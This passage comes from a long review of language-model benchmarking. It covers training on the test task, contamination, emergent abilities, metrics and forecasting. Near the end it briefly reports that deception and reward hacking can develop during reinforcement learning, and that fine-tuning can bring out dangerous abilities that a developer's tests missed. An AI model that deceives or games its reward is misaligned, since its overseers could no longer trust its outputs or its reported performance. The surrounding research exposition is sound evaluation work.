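The evidence for the last inference depends partly on judgement. About 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, but the dataset accepts only one. Top-5 accuracy was meant to compensate for this, but it can give odd results. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for naming that breed even if its other four guesses are a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no credit, although all five could be reasonable guesses for a picture of a dog in a street.

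Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend limiting the claim about ImageNet to rankings. This solves most of the problem with extrapolation, and they agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that the narrower claim is enough for tracking engineering progress in computer vision. Limiting the claim solves much less of the problem with conceptualization, as the cow example shows.

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, the scores were more useful than the ranking. The 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds in the United States. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent's layoff. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winner for school grades changed in more than half the cases, but this hardly affected the main finding that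 every model predicted poorly.

The low scores still don't prove that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families but had 12,942 features, so better models might need more examples. Interviews with 40 of the families revealed relevant facts that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be weak, especially for young people and marginalised groups.

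Claims about the abilities of language models need still more support. Nobody can observe an ability such as moral judgement directly, so Freiesleben and Zezulka require such claims to rest on a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and on test items that represent the behaviour the theory predicts. They find it ironic that researchers now use benchmarks to make claims about general intelligence, since DARPA adopted benchmarks to replace such claims with results on narrow tasks.

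Psychologists also check whether tests of the same ability agree, and whether tests of different abilities agree less. Stable rankings support a benchmark on the first check but can count against it on the second. If a mathematics test and a test of social understanding rank every model in the same order, both may be measuring general ability, amount of training, or familiarity with test questions. This ambiguity matters for language models, whose rankings on different benchmarks become more similar after identical fine-tuning.

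## Comparing 56 released models before and after the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave 56 released language models the same extra training and compared their scores before and after. Nobody can afford to retrain all the released models on a shared dataset, as Salaudeen and Hardt did with image classifiers on ImageNot. Before the extra training, newer models scored far higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, but afterwards their lead almost disappeared.

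### Training on the test task and contamination

Training on the test task means using knowledge of the evaluation task during training. Unlike data contamination, it doesn't require any test items in the training data. For example, a developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions can train a model on 100,000 other multiple-choice questions. The model's score will probably rise even if none of the benchmark's questions are in the training data.

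Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found examples in developers' own technical reports:

- *Instructions in pretraining.* The pretraining data of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo include instruction data, which pair requests with suitable answers.
- *Rewritten text.* The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like tasks such as question answering.
- *Data chosen by benchmark results.* The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of pretraining data and used benchmark results to choose among them. This can favour text that resembles the tests even if nobody adds a single question.

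*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the last of these practices. The researchers trained their own models on documents selected to match a group of ten benchmarks. On one collection of web text, these models reached the same average score as models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a leading filtered dataset, with only 55% as much computing. However, the method did not beat every alternative on MMLU with this collection. Selecting documents for a single benchmark raised the score on that benchmark but often lowered scores on others.

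Researchers agree that test items should never be in the training data, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A model that can only continue web pages is awkward to use, so developers have good reasons to teach it to answer questions. But comparisons become misleading when one developer does more of this than another. The researchers compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train.

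Language benchmarks of the 2010s avoided the problem because researchers fine-tuned every model on the same training data before the test. After the release of GPT-3 in 2020, evaluators increasingly put a few solved examples into the prompt instead. This is simpler, but it prepares a model much less than the hundreds of thousands of task examples that some newer models are trained on, so some models are still better prepared for the test than others.

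Contamination is also common. According to *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), widely used open pretraining datasets contain 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The two practices are also not sharply separated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study "soft contamination", the presence of reworded test items in the training data. A search for exact copies would miss these items, but a model could still learn the answers from them.

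### The models and the fine-tuning

All 56 are base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned to be chat assistants. They range from Pythia 70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included only models with a public count of training tokens, the words and word fragments that a model learns from.

They estimated pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's main training run, as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took nearly as many operations, about 7.2 × 10²³.

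The researchers tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples. They divided the models at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining around that time. Of the 56 models, 34 date from before that month, two from that month and 20 from 2024.

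The researchers fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Each model went through the data three times. This is very little data compared with pretraining. For Llama 2 7B, the mathematics data add about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion used in pretraining. Fine-tuning all the models still took about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours, while running the tests took about 400.

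### The regression

A simple comparison of average scores would favour whichever group had used more compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε.

Its terms are:

- *A* is the model's accuracy on the benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *C* is its pretraining compute. The formula uses the logarithm because accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.
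- *c*ₑ is the point of emergence, the value of log *C* at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. Below it, the maximum is 0 and more compute does not help. Fine-tuning also moves this point to smaller models.
- α is the slope, or how much accuracy rises per unit of log *C* beyond that point.
- *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
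- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU, with its four options, and practically 0 on GSM8K.
- ε is random noise, meaning whatever the other terms don't explain.

Suppose accuracy on MMLU starts to rise from 25% at 10²² operations and then gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The formula predicts an accuracy of 45% for an older model with 10²³ operations. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should reach 52.3%. The older model would need about 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

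Models from one family share much of their data and design, so the researchers did not count the eight Pythia models as eight independent pieces of evidence when they calculated statistical significance. The formula explains over 90% of the variation in accuracy in the main comparisons, but it assumes that the lead is the same at every level of compute. The six smallest Pythia models used less compute than any newer model, all of which used at least about 7 × 10²¹ operations.

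### The newer models' lead

Before fine-tuning, newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K at equal compute. After fine-tuning, the difference was half a point on each benchmark, with older models ahead on MMLU, and was not statistically significant. Many older models that had scored no better than guessing gained ten points or more, while newer models gained little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models had already been trained on a lot of similar data.

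Three model families illustrate the change. Pythia was trained on a collection of curated texts that probably contains little task data, Llama 2 mostly on web pages, and Qwen 1.5 on data that explicitly include instructions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family at any level of compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance, so making Pythia larger could have seemed pointless. After fine-tuning, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

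### Recreating the lead

If training on the test task explains the newer models' lead, fine-tuning older models on the task should also give them a lead over the originals. The researchers took the older models trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations and fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass through the task data. At equal compute, the copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, as one would expect if some newer models had little or no such training.

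The researchers then gave the copies and the originals the same further fine-tuning, and the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This is good evidence for the method, because here they knew what had caused the lead. The experiment shows that training on the test task can produce a lead of the observed size, but not that it did so in the newer models.

The researchers also trained a program to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, these figures fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. The GSM8K result is more informative, because the program was not much better than guessing on MMLU even before the replacement, and such a small set of models gives only a rough estimate.

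### The same questions in two formats

Another test separates the effect of practising a question format from that of memorising answers. It uses ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Questions in both have four possible answers, but evaluators usually use a cloze format, which leaves the answers out of the prompt. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most likely one as its choice. On MMLU, by contrast, the prompt lists all four options and the model has to pick one.

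In the cloze format, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant. With the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After all models had trained on the multiple-choice data, these differences fell to 1.4 and 0.9 points and were no longer significant.

If newer models had memorised the answers to ARC and HellaSwag, they should have had an advantage in both formats. Their advantage appeared only in the multiple-choice format, so practice with that format is a better explanation.

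The researchers also ran the reverse test on MMLU. When they removed the answer options and scored it in the cloze format, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points and was not significant. Newer models therefore score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more. Some small models struggle with the multiple-choice format and strongly prefer option A whatever the question.

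The cloze version of MMLU could hide some real differences in knowledge, because a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the options. Memorised letters could also explain the MMLU result if it is considered alone, because a model that has learned that the answer to a question is B gains nothing when there are no letters. They are less likely to explain the result for HellaSwag, whose usual format has no lettered options.

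Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that training on the test task may affect scores more than contamination does. Almost all of the models they tested came out after MMLU and GSM8K became public, so the older ones could have seen the test items too. Contamination may still have raised the scores of particular models.

### Effects on rankings and apparent progress

The same fine-tuning also changed the ranking of the 56 models. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and the largest moves were 16 and 21 places respectively. A random reordering of 56 models would move each by about 19 places on average. The old ranking therefore still contained information, but the average move on GSM8K was about two fifths of the random figure.

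Some of these changes in rank are unimportant, even if large, because models that score no better than guessing have no meaningful order before fine-tuning. Still, the result limits Hardt's thesis about reliable rankings, because here the ranking partly reflected how much each developer had prepared its model for the task. A later Tübingen study of 61 models examines whether rankings on different benchmarks agree better once the models have had the same preparation.

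The lead of newer models also makes progress look faster than it was. To measure this, the researchers drew a line through the highest accuracy any older model reached at or below each level of compute, and a second line in the same way for all models. The area between the lines represents the improvement since November 2023. Fine-tuning reduced this area sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08. The areas depend on a few record-setting models, so the exact factors are less certain than the direction.

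The measure covers only accuracy per unit of compute and leaves out other kinds of progress. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which used slightly more pretraining compute. But it has less than an eighth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run and fine-tune, which helps universities and small companies.

The results also raise doubts about what developers call high-quality data. Developers often judge a pretraining dataset by the benchmark scores of models trained on it, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that some of the datasets judged best simply contain more text that resembles the tests. DCLM-Baseline's creators, for example, selected its web pages with the help of a popular dataset meant for tuning models after pretraining.

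### Other groups of models

Dividing the models at November 2023 could have been a lucky choice, so the researchers repeated the comparison with other divisions. The table gives the size of the difference between the two groups in percentage points at equal compute, regardless of which group leads.

| Groups compared | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, split at September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
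| Base models, split at November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, split at January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| Base models trained mainly on English, or on English and Chinese | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Chat and instruction models, split at November 2023 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The results for September and January are only a mild test, because moving the date by two months leaves most models in the same group. The division by language is more informative. Several families trained on English and Chinese, such as Baichuan and InternLM, are older than November 2023, while several mainly English ones, such as Gemma and Llama 3, are newer. Models trained on both languages had a clear lead before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so the first scores do not show that Chinese text makes models better at mathematics.

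The last row covers 36 models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. Newer models had a smaller lead here, probably because such tuning usually includes some benchmark data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that newer models still led because developers in early and mid-2023 tuned their chat models to please users, and only later to score well on benchmarks.

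### Five newer benchmarks

In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, replaced the tests on its leaderboard, partly because of contamination. It considered GPQA safe because access to the test set is restricted, and MuSR and MMLU Pro because they were new. If contamination had caused the newer models' lead, that lead should not have appeared on these three benchmarks.

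The researchers tested their 56 base models on these benchmarks and two others from the new leaderboard, before and after the fine-tuning they had designed for MMLU and GSM8K. The table again gives differences in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Content | Lead before | Difference after | Significant after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Harder knowledge questions with ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
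| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | Reasoning | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Newer models had a significant lead on all five tests before fine-tuning, including the three that Hugging Face considered free of contamination. A secret or freshly written test set therefore doesn't prevent training on the test task, because developers only need to know what kind of questions to expect. The leads are small partly because the tests were hard for these models. On GPQA, the best model scored only about ten points higher than the worst.

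The fine-tuning removed the lead on GPQA and MuSR, but only a third of it on MMLU Pro and about a fifth on MATH Level 5. The researchers think their data did not suit these last two tests. Most multiple-choice questions in the data had four options, so the models had little practice with the answer letters E to J, which MMLU Pro also uses. When the researchers deleted six wrong answers from every MMLU Pro question, fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant, and this supports their explanation. For MATH Level 5, they suggest differences in how formulas are written in the problems but do not report checking this, so some of that lead may reflect better mathematics.

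### The causal assumptions

The regression shows that the lead disappears after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues need further assumptions, stated in an appendix, to conclude that training on the test task caused the lead. In their causal diagram, a model's date influences both its compute and the amount of test task training it received. Compute may also influence that amount, since a larger dataset may contain more task examples. Date, compute and test task training all influence accuracy.

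Developers rarely reveal how much they trained on the test task, so nobody can measure this directly. The researchers treat their fine-tuning as an intervention that brings every model to the same level of test task training. They use the part of the newer models' lead that disappears after fine-tuning to estimate the effect of test task training, and the part that remains to estimate the effect of everything else that changed over time, apart from compute.

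| Part of the newer models' lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Due to training on the test task | 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 points (3.2) |
| Due to other changes, at equal compute | −0.4 points (0.9) | 0.0 points (3.2) |

The estimate for other changes is precise on MMLU but not on GSM8K, where the standard error is 3.2 points. The GSM8K data are compatible with a true lead of up to about 6 points, almost a third of the original one. Newer models may therefore still have some other advantage in mathematics, even though the difference isn't significant.

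This interpretation assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has a similar effect to task data in pretraining. The experiment with the copies of older models makes this plausible, because the copies' scores resembled those of newer models. The interpretation also assumes that task training saturates, so that after enough of it, more no longer helps. Otherwise, a newer model would keep its advantage after the same fine-tuning. The researchers point out that older models caught up, which suggests that the fine-tuning was sufficient. But this argument is partly circular, because the catching up is also the result they want to explain.

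Finally, the model adds the effects together. It assumes that a given amount of task training raises accuracy equally for all models, and that fine-tuning does not change any other advantage the newer models have.

### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

This last assumption could be wrong, because heavy fine-tuning might overwrite what made a newer model better. Equal scores would then be a product of the method. But models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, and the regression explained 98.9% of the variation on MMLU and 95.8% on GSM8K, more than it did before. Any real advantage that fine-tuning removed would therefore have to be unrelated to compute.

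Newer models might also respond badly to fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. This could matter here because Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B on fewer than 30. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and the Qwen 2 family, did get worse when fine-tuned with the researchers' standard settings. For these models, the researchers lowered the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters, to a tenth of its standard value.

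As a check, the researchers tried five learning rates and gave each newer model the one that produced its best MMLU score, while older models kept their original rate. The gap moved from half a point in favour of older models to half a point in favour of newer ones. Poorly chosen learning rates therefore do not explain why the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared, although other settings could still matter.

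The strongest evidence against the critic's objection comes from the cloze version of MMLU, which showed no significant lead. That test involved no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have hidden a difference in it.

GSM8K has no equivalent test, and its result is harder to interpret because the 600,000 practice problems teach mathematics as well as a format. If an older model catches up after training on them, anyone can add the missing skill with a little fine-tuning, but the newer model already had it at release. For someone who wants to use a model as released, the original score is the better guide, provided that it also holds for similar problems outside the benchmark. The adjusted score is more useful to a company that plans to fine-tune the model, or to a researcher who wants to know whether developers have found better ways to turn compute into ability.

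### Age and size of the models

The most recent models tested, the Qwen 2 family, date from June 2024. The study also provides little evidence about large models, because the newer group contains none with more than 20 billion parameters. Larger models, or models that receive much more training after pretraining, may gain less from practising a format. Developers may also have since found improvements that the same fine-tuning would not cancel out.

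Repeating the study on the leading commercial systems would be difficult. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so an evaluator needs either the parameters themselves or a fine-tuning service from the company. The evaluator also needs enough suitable task data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge may be expensive or may not exist for many tasks. A lack of data isn't a problem if the developers lack it too, but if a company has trained its model on private task examples, an outsider may be unable to give competing models the same preparation.

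## Emergent abilities after equal preparation

A language model's loss in predicting text usually falls smoothly as pretraining compute increases, but scores on particular tasks can follow a different pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing while models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

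On MMLU, one of their examples, models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families scored at chance with about 10²² training operations or fewer, and well above chance with 3 to 5 × 10²³. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until 2 × 10²² operations and LaMDA models until 10²³.

Experts had also misread such failures. The largest GPT-3 model could not correctly judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of the same general type trained with about eight times as much compute, succeeded at the task without the changes they had proposed.

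If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too, such as deception or help with making biological weapons. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023).

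Wei and colleagues did not think size was the only cause of emergent abilities. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two larger models, LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B, did not. They suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this.

### All-or-nothing metrics

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*, as (*N*/*c*)^α with a negative α. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has *L* tokens and counts as correct only when all of them are right, the model's accuracy is roughly that probability to the power *L*.

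The table is an illustration with five-digit answers, one token per digit, and a loss that halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Chance that one digit is right | Expected wrong digits out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
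| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, but in the last column alone, it looks as if two models can't add and then performance improves rapidly. A small test set exaggerates this effect, because the smallest model would get only about one problem in 3,000 right.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the curves became much smoother. When they used more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics. One gives a point only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models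 by choosing a harsh metric.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", which claims more than the experiments show. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objects in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Jason Wei replies in the same article that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. A metric that improves smoothly while the answers are still wrong is little help to someone who wants to know when a model will start to produce correct sums.

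Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also question the substitute metric in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which they have since extended. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, the answer has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They add that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, show jumps even when the metric gives partial credit.

### The Brier score

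For multiple-choice questions, the usual smooth alternative to accuracy is the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Suppose a better model gives the correct option a probability of 36%, one wrong option 40% and the other two 12% each. The answer still scores 0 on accuracy, but the Brier score has improved to 0.60. If the 36% and the 40% are swapped, the Brier score improves only a little, to 0.52, while accuracy on this question goes from 0 to 1. A jump that comes only from the all-or-nothing rule should therefore disappear under the Brier score, as the LaMDA models' jumps did on several BIG-Bench tasks.

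Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored their 56 models on MMLU with the Brier score and still saw a sharp improvement between 10²² and 10²³ operations. They saw the same on ARC and HellaSwag when they put the questions into MMLU's format, so the metric alone can't explain these jumps.

With the cloze format, which leaves the options out of the prompt, the curves were smoother even when accuracy was the metric. This is probably because a standard MMLU question requires a model to identify the answer and also match it to the right letter. Suppose a model has learned 40% of the answers but can't match them to letters. It will score 25%, the same as a model that has learned none. Once it can use the letters, it will score 55%, because it will also guess a quarter of the rest correctly. The Brier score doesn't help before that point, since the probabilities of the letters A to D don't reflect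 what the model has learned. The cloze format compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, so it can detect this learning earlier.

### Moving the onset with practice

If small models fail partly for lack of practice, fine-tuning should allow models to succeed at smaller sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on the models from before November 2023, which had probably had the least practice. At several points during fine-tuning, they measured accuracy on MMLU and estimated the point of emergence, or onset, with the same kind of formula they used to compare old and new models. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

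| | Before fine-tuning | After 64,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated onset, in operations | about 10²² | about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Model of roughly that scale | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 410M |
| Variation explained by a straight line (R²) | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Training on 64,000 examples, less than one pass through the practice questions, was enough for the ability to emerge in models with about a seventeenth of the compute. Results on GSM8K were similar.

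The fit is better largely because the onset comes earlier. A straight line fits badly when accuracy is flat at first and then rises. Before fine-tuning, six of the older models lay below the onset. Afterwards only two did, so almost all the points were on the rising part. All six are Pythia models, so the evidence about the lowest amounts of compute comes from a single family.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2024, stated that emergent behaviour would "largely vanish" after the adjustment. In the April 2025 version, it disappears "gradually" as models train on the test task. The data support the later wording. The onset moved further down with more training on the task, but it did not disappear, and the two smallest models were still below it. The results also cover only a few benchmarks, while Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, many of which nobody has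 tested in this way.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a language model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong argument that some jumps are real under any metric. A lack of layers can't explain why models trained with between 6 × 10²⁰ and 10²² operations scored at chance on MMLU, because fine-tuning raised them above chance without adding layers. It may still explain jumps on other tasks.

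### Surprises in models as released

An evaluator who tests models only as their developers release them would still see the original curve. On MMLU, the older models trained with 10²¹ operations would appear to do no better than guessing, and the next generation might suddenly do well. The adjusted curve shows that the smaller models were close to the ability, but the evaluator can learn this only by fine-tuning them, which requires suspecting the ability in advance and having examples of the task.

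If a developer tests a model on a dangerous task and finds that it gives no help, a user with access to the parameters could still bring out the ability by fine-tuning the model on a modest amount of data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that, for safety purposes, how fine-tuned, specialised models scale may be more informative than how general models do.

### Predicting an ability from smaller models

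Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned the moving onset into a forecasting method. They wanted to know when unmodified larger models would rise above chance, using only models that had not yet done so. Instead of compute, they measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss *L*, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Their formula for accuracy is

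*A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *B* is the accuracy before the onset, *E* is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and *A* determines how steeply it rises. With *D* fine-tuning examples, they found that the onset follows

*E(D)* = *k* · (log *D*)^*a* + *C*.

They fine-tuned many copies of a small model on different amounts of data, estimated *k*, *a* and *C* from the results, and extended the curve down to the handful of solved examples in a normal prompt. This gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

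For the main test, Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining, to predict when the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions would start to succeed. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of loss of the true onset. They then removed the best small models from the data to see how early they could make a prediction. They could do so with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on a test of grammar and one of common sense.

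A margin of 0.1 nats may be less strict than it sounds. In a case study on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would begin to emerge at a loss 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would require a model with about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. At that scale, a small error in the predicted loss leads to a large error in the predicted model size. Nobody can check the forecast, since Meta never released such a model.

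A fourfold lead in compute gives a developer some warning, but perhaps less than one generation of models. For abilities that have already begun to improve, OpenAI has made predictions from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused. They expect the method to work less well for agents that must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a single task may not be enough.

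Their results support the Tübingen findings. The onset moved with fine-tuning in a different set of models, and the jumps on MMLU and the common sense test remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

### Learning from the prompt

Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that most emergent abilities are in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that depended on memory and one that depended on grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that tuning models to follow instructions improves their scores but does not give them reasoning abilities.

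This view makes the list of separate abilities much shorter, but it does not explain why larger models learn better from a prompt. It also does not fully explain the MMLU results, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put five solved examples in every prompt and the smaller models still scored at chance until they were fine-tuned. Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion about reasoning applies to newer models, which do far better on mathematics and science.

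### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The survey by Berti and colleagues covers several later studies that disagree about sudden abilities, partly because they measure different things. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard. They found no sharp transition on any benchmark, and scores changed gradually with model size and sometimes fell. But a leaderboard mixes models with very different preparation. If each model family jumps at a different size, the average over thousands of models will still be smooth.

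Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. If that share is 20% at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing failure followed by success, which would look like a sudden ability. Runs also split into two groups when the researchers retrained parts of two Qwen models 80 times on web text mixed with multiple-choice questions, and the split remained under a continuous metric.

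Companies usually train a large model only once, so they can't see this distribution. Zhao and colleagues' result also suggests a limit to equal preparation, because two identical models near the onset could receive the same training and still perform very differently.

Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, a model of a given size memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition was equally clear in the loss, so a harsh metric did not cause it. Like the Tübingen experiments, this result shows that the size at which an ability appears depends on how much relevant material the model has seen. It also shows that learning itself can have a threshold, and fine-tuning on the test task may lower that threshold without removing it.

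Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that no performance curve can settle the dispute. They argue that emergence in physics and biology means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. Showing this in a language model would require finding an internal mechanism that explains the ability. Their standard is useful for understanding how a model works, but a developer who wants advance warning of an ability can use a reliable forecast without knowing the mechanism.

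Most of this research concerns pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers they generate. Sun and Wang found a significant difference between models with and without further training after pretraining, but no significant difference between those tuned by reinforcement learning and those tuned in other ways. Berti and colleagues report that models shift from following procedures to planning strategies during reinforcement learning. They list deception and reward hacking (earning the reward in unintended ways) among the harmful behaviours that can develop.

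The usual plots against pretraining compute are poorly suited to reasoning models because they leave out both reinforcement learning and the extra computation a model uses for each answer. Two models with the same pretraining compute may therefore have had very different amounts of training, and a gradual gain from reinforcement learning could look like a jump. To distinguish a gradual gain from a jump, researchers would have to test one model at many stages of its reinforcement learning and repeat the training from several random starting points.

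## Ranking models after identical fine-tuning

Benchmarks often rank language models differently, even when they test similar skills. If this happens because developers prepared their models for different tests, preparing every model the same way should make the rankings more similar. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks.

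They wanted to find out whether a ranking of models on one benchmark would hold on others, so they compared two ways of testing. In direct evaluation, the evaluator tests each model as its developer released it. In train-before-test, the evaluator first fine-tunes every model on the same training data for a benchmark and then tests it. The study of 56 models had used such fine-tuning to compare older and newer models.

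### The procedure

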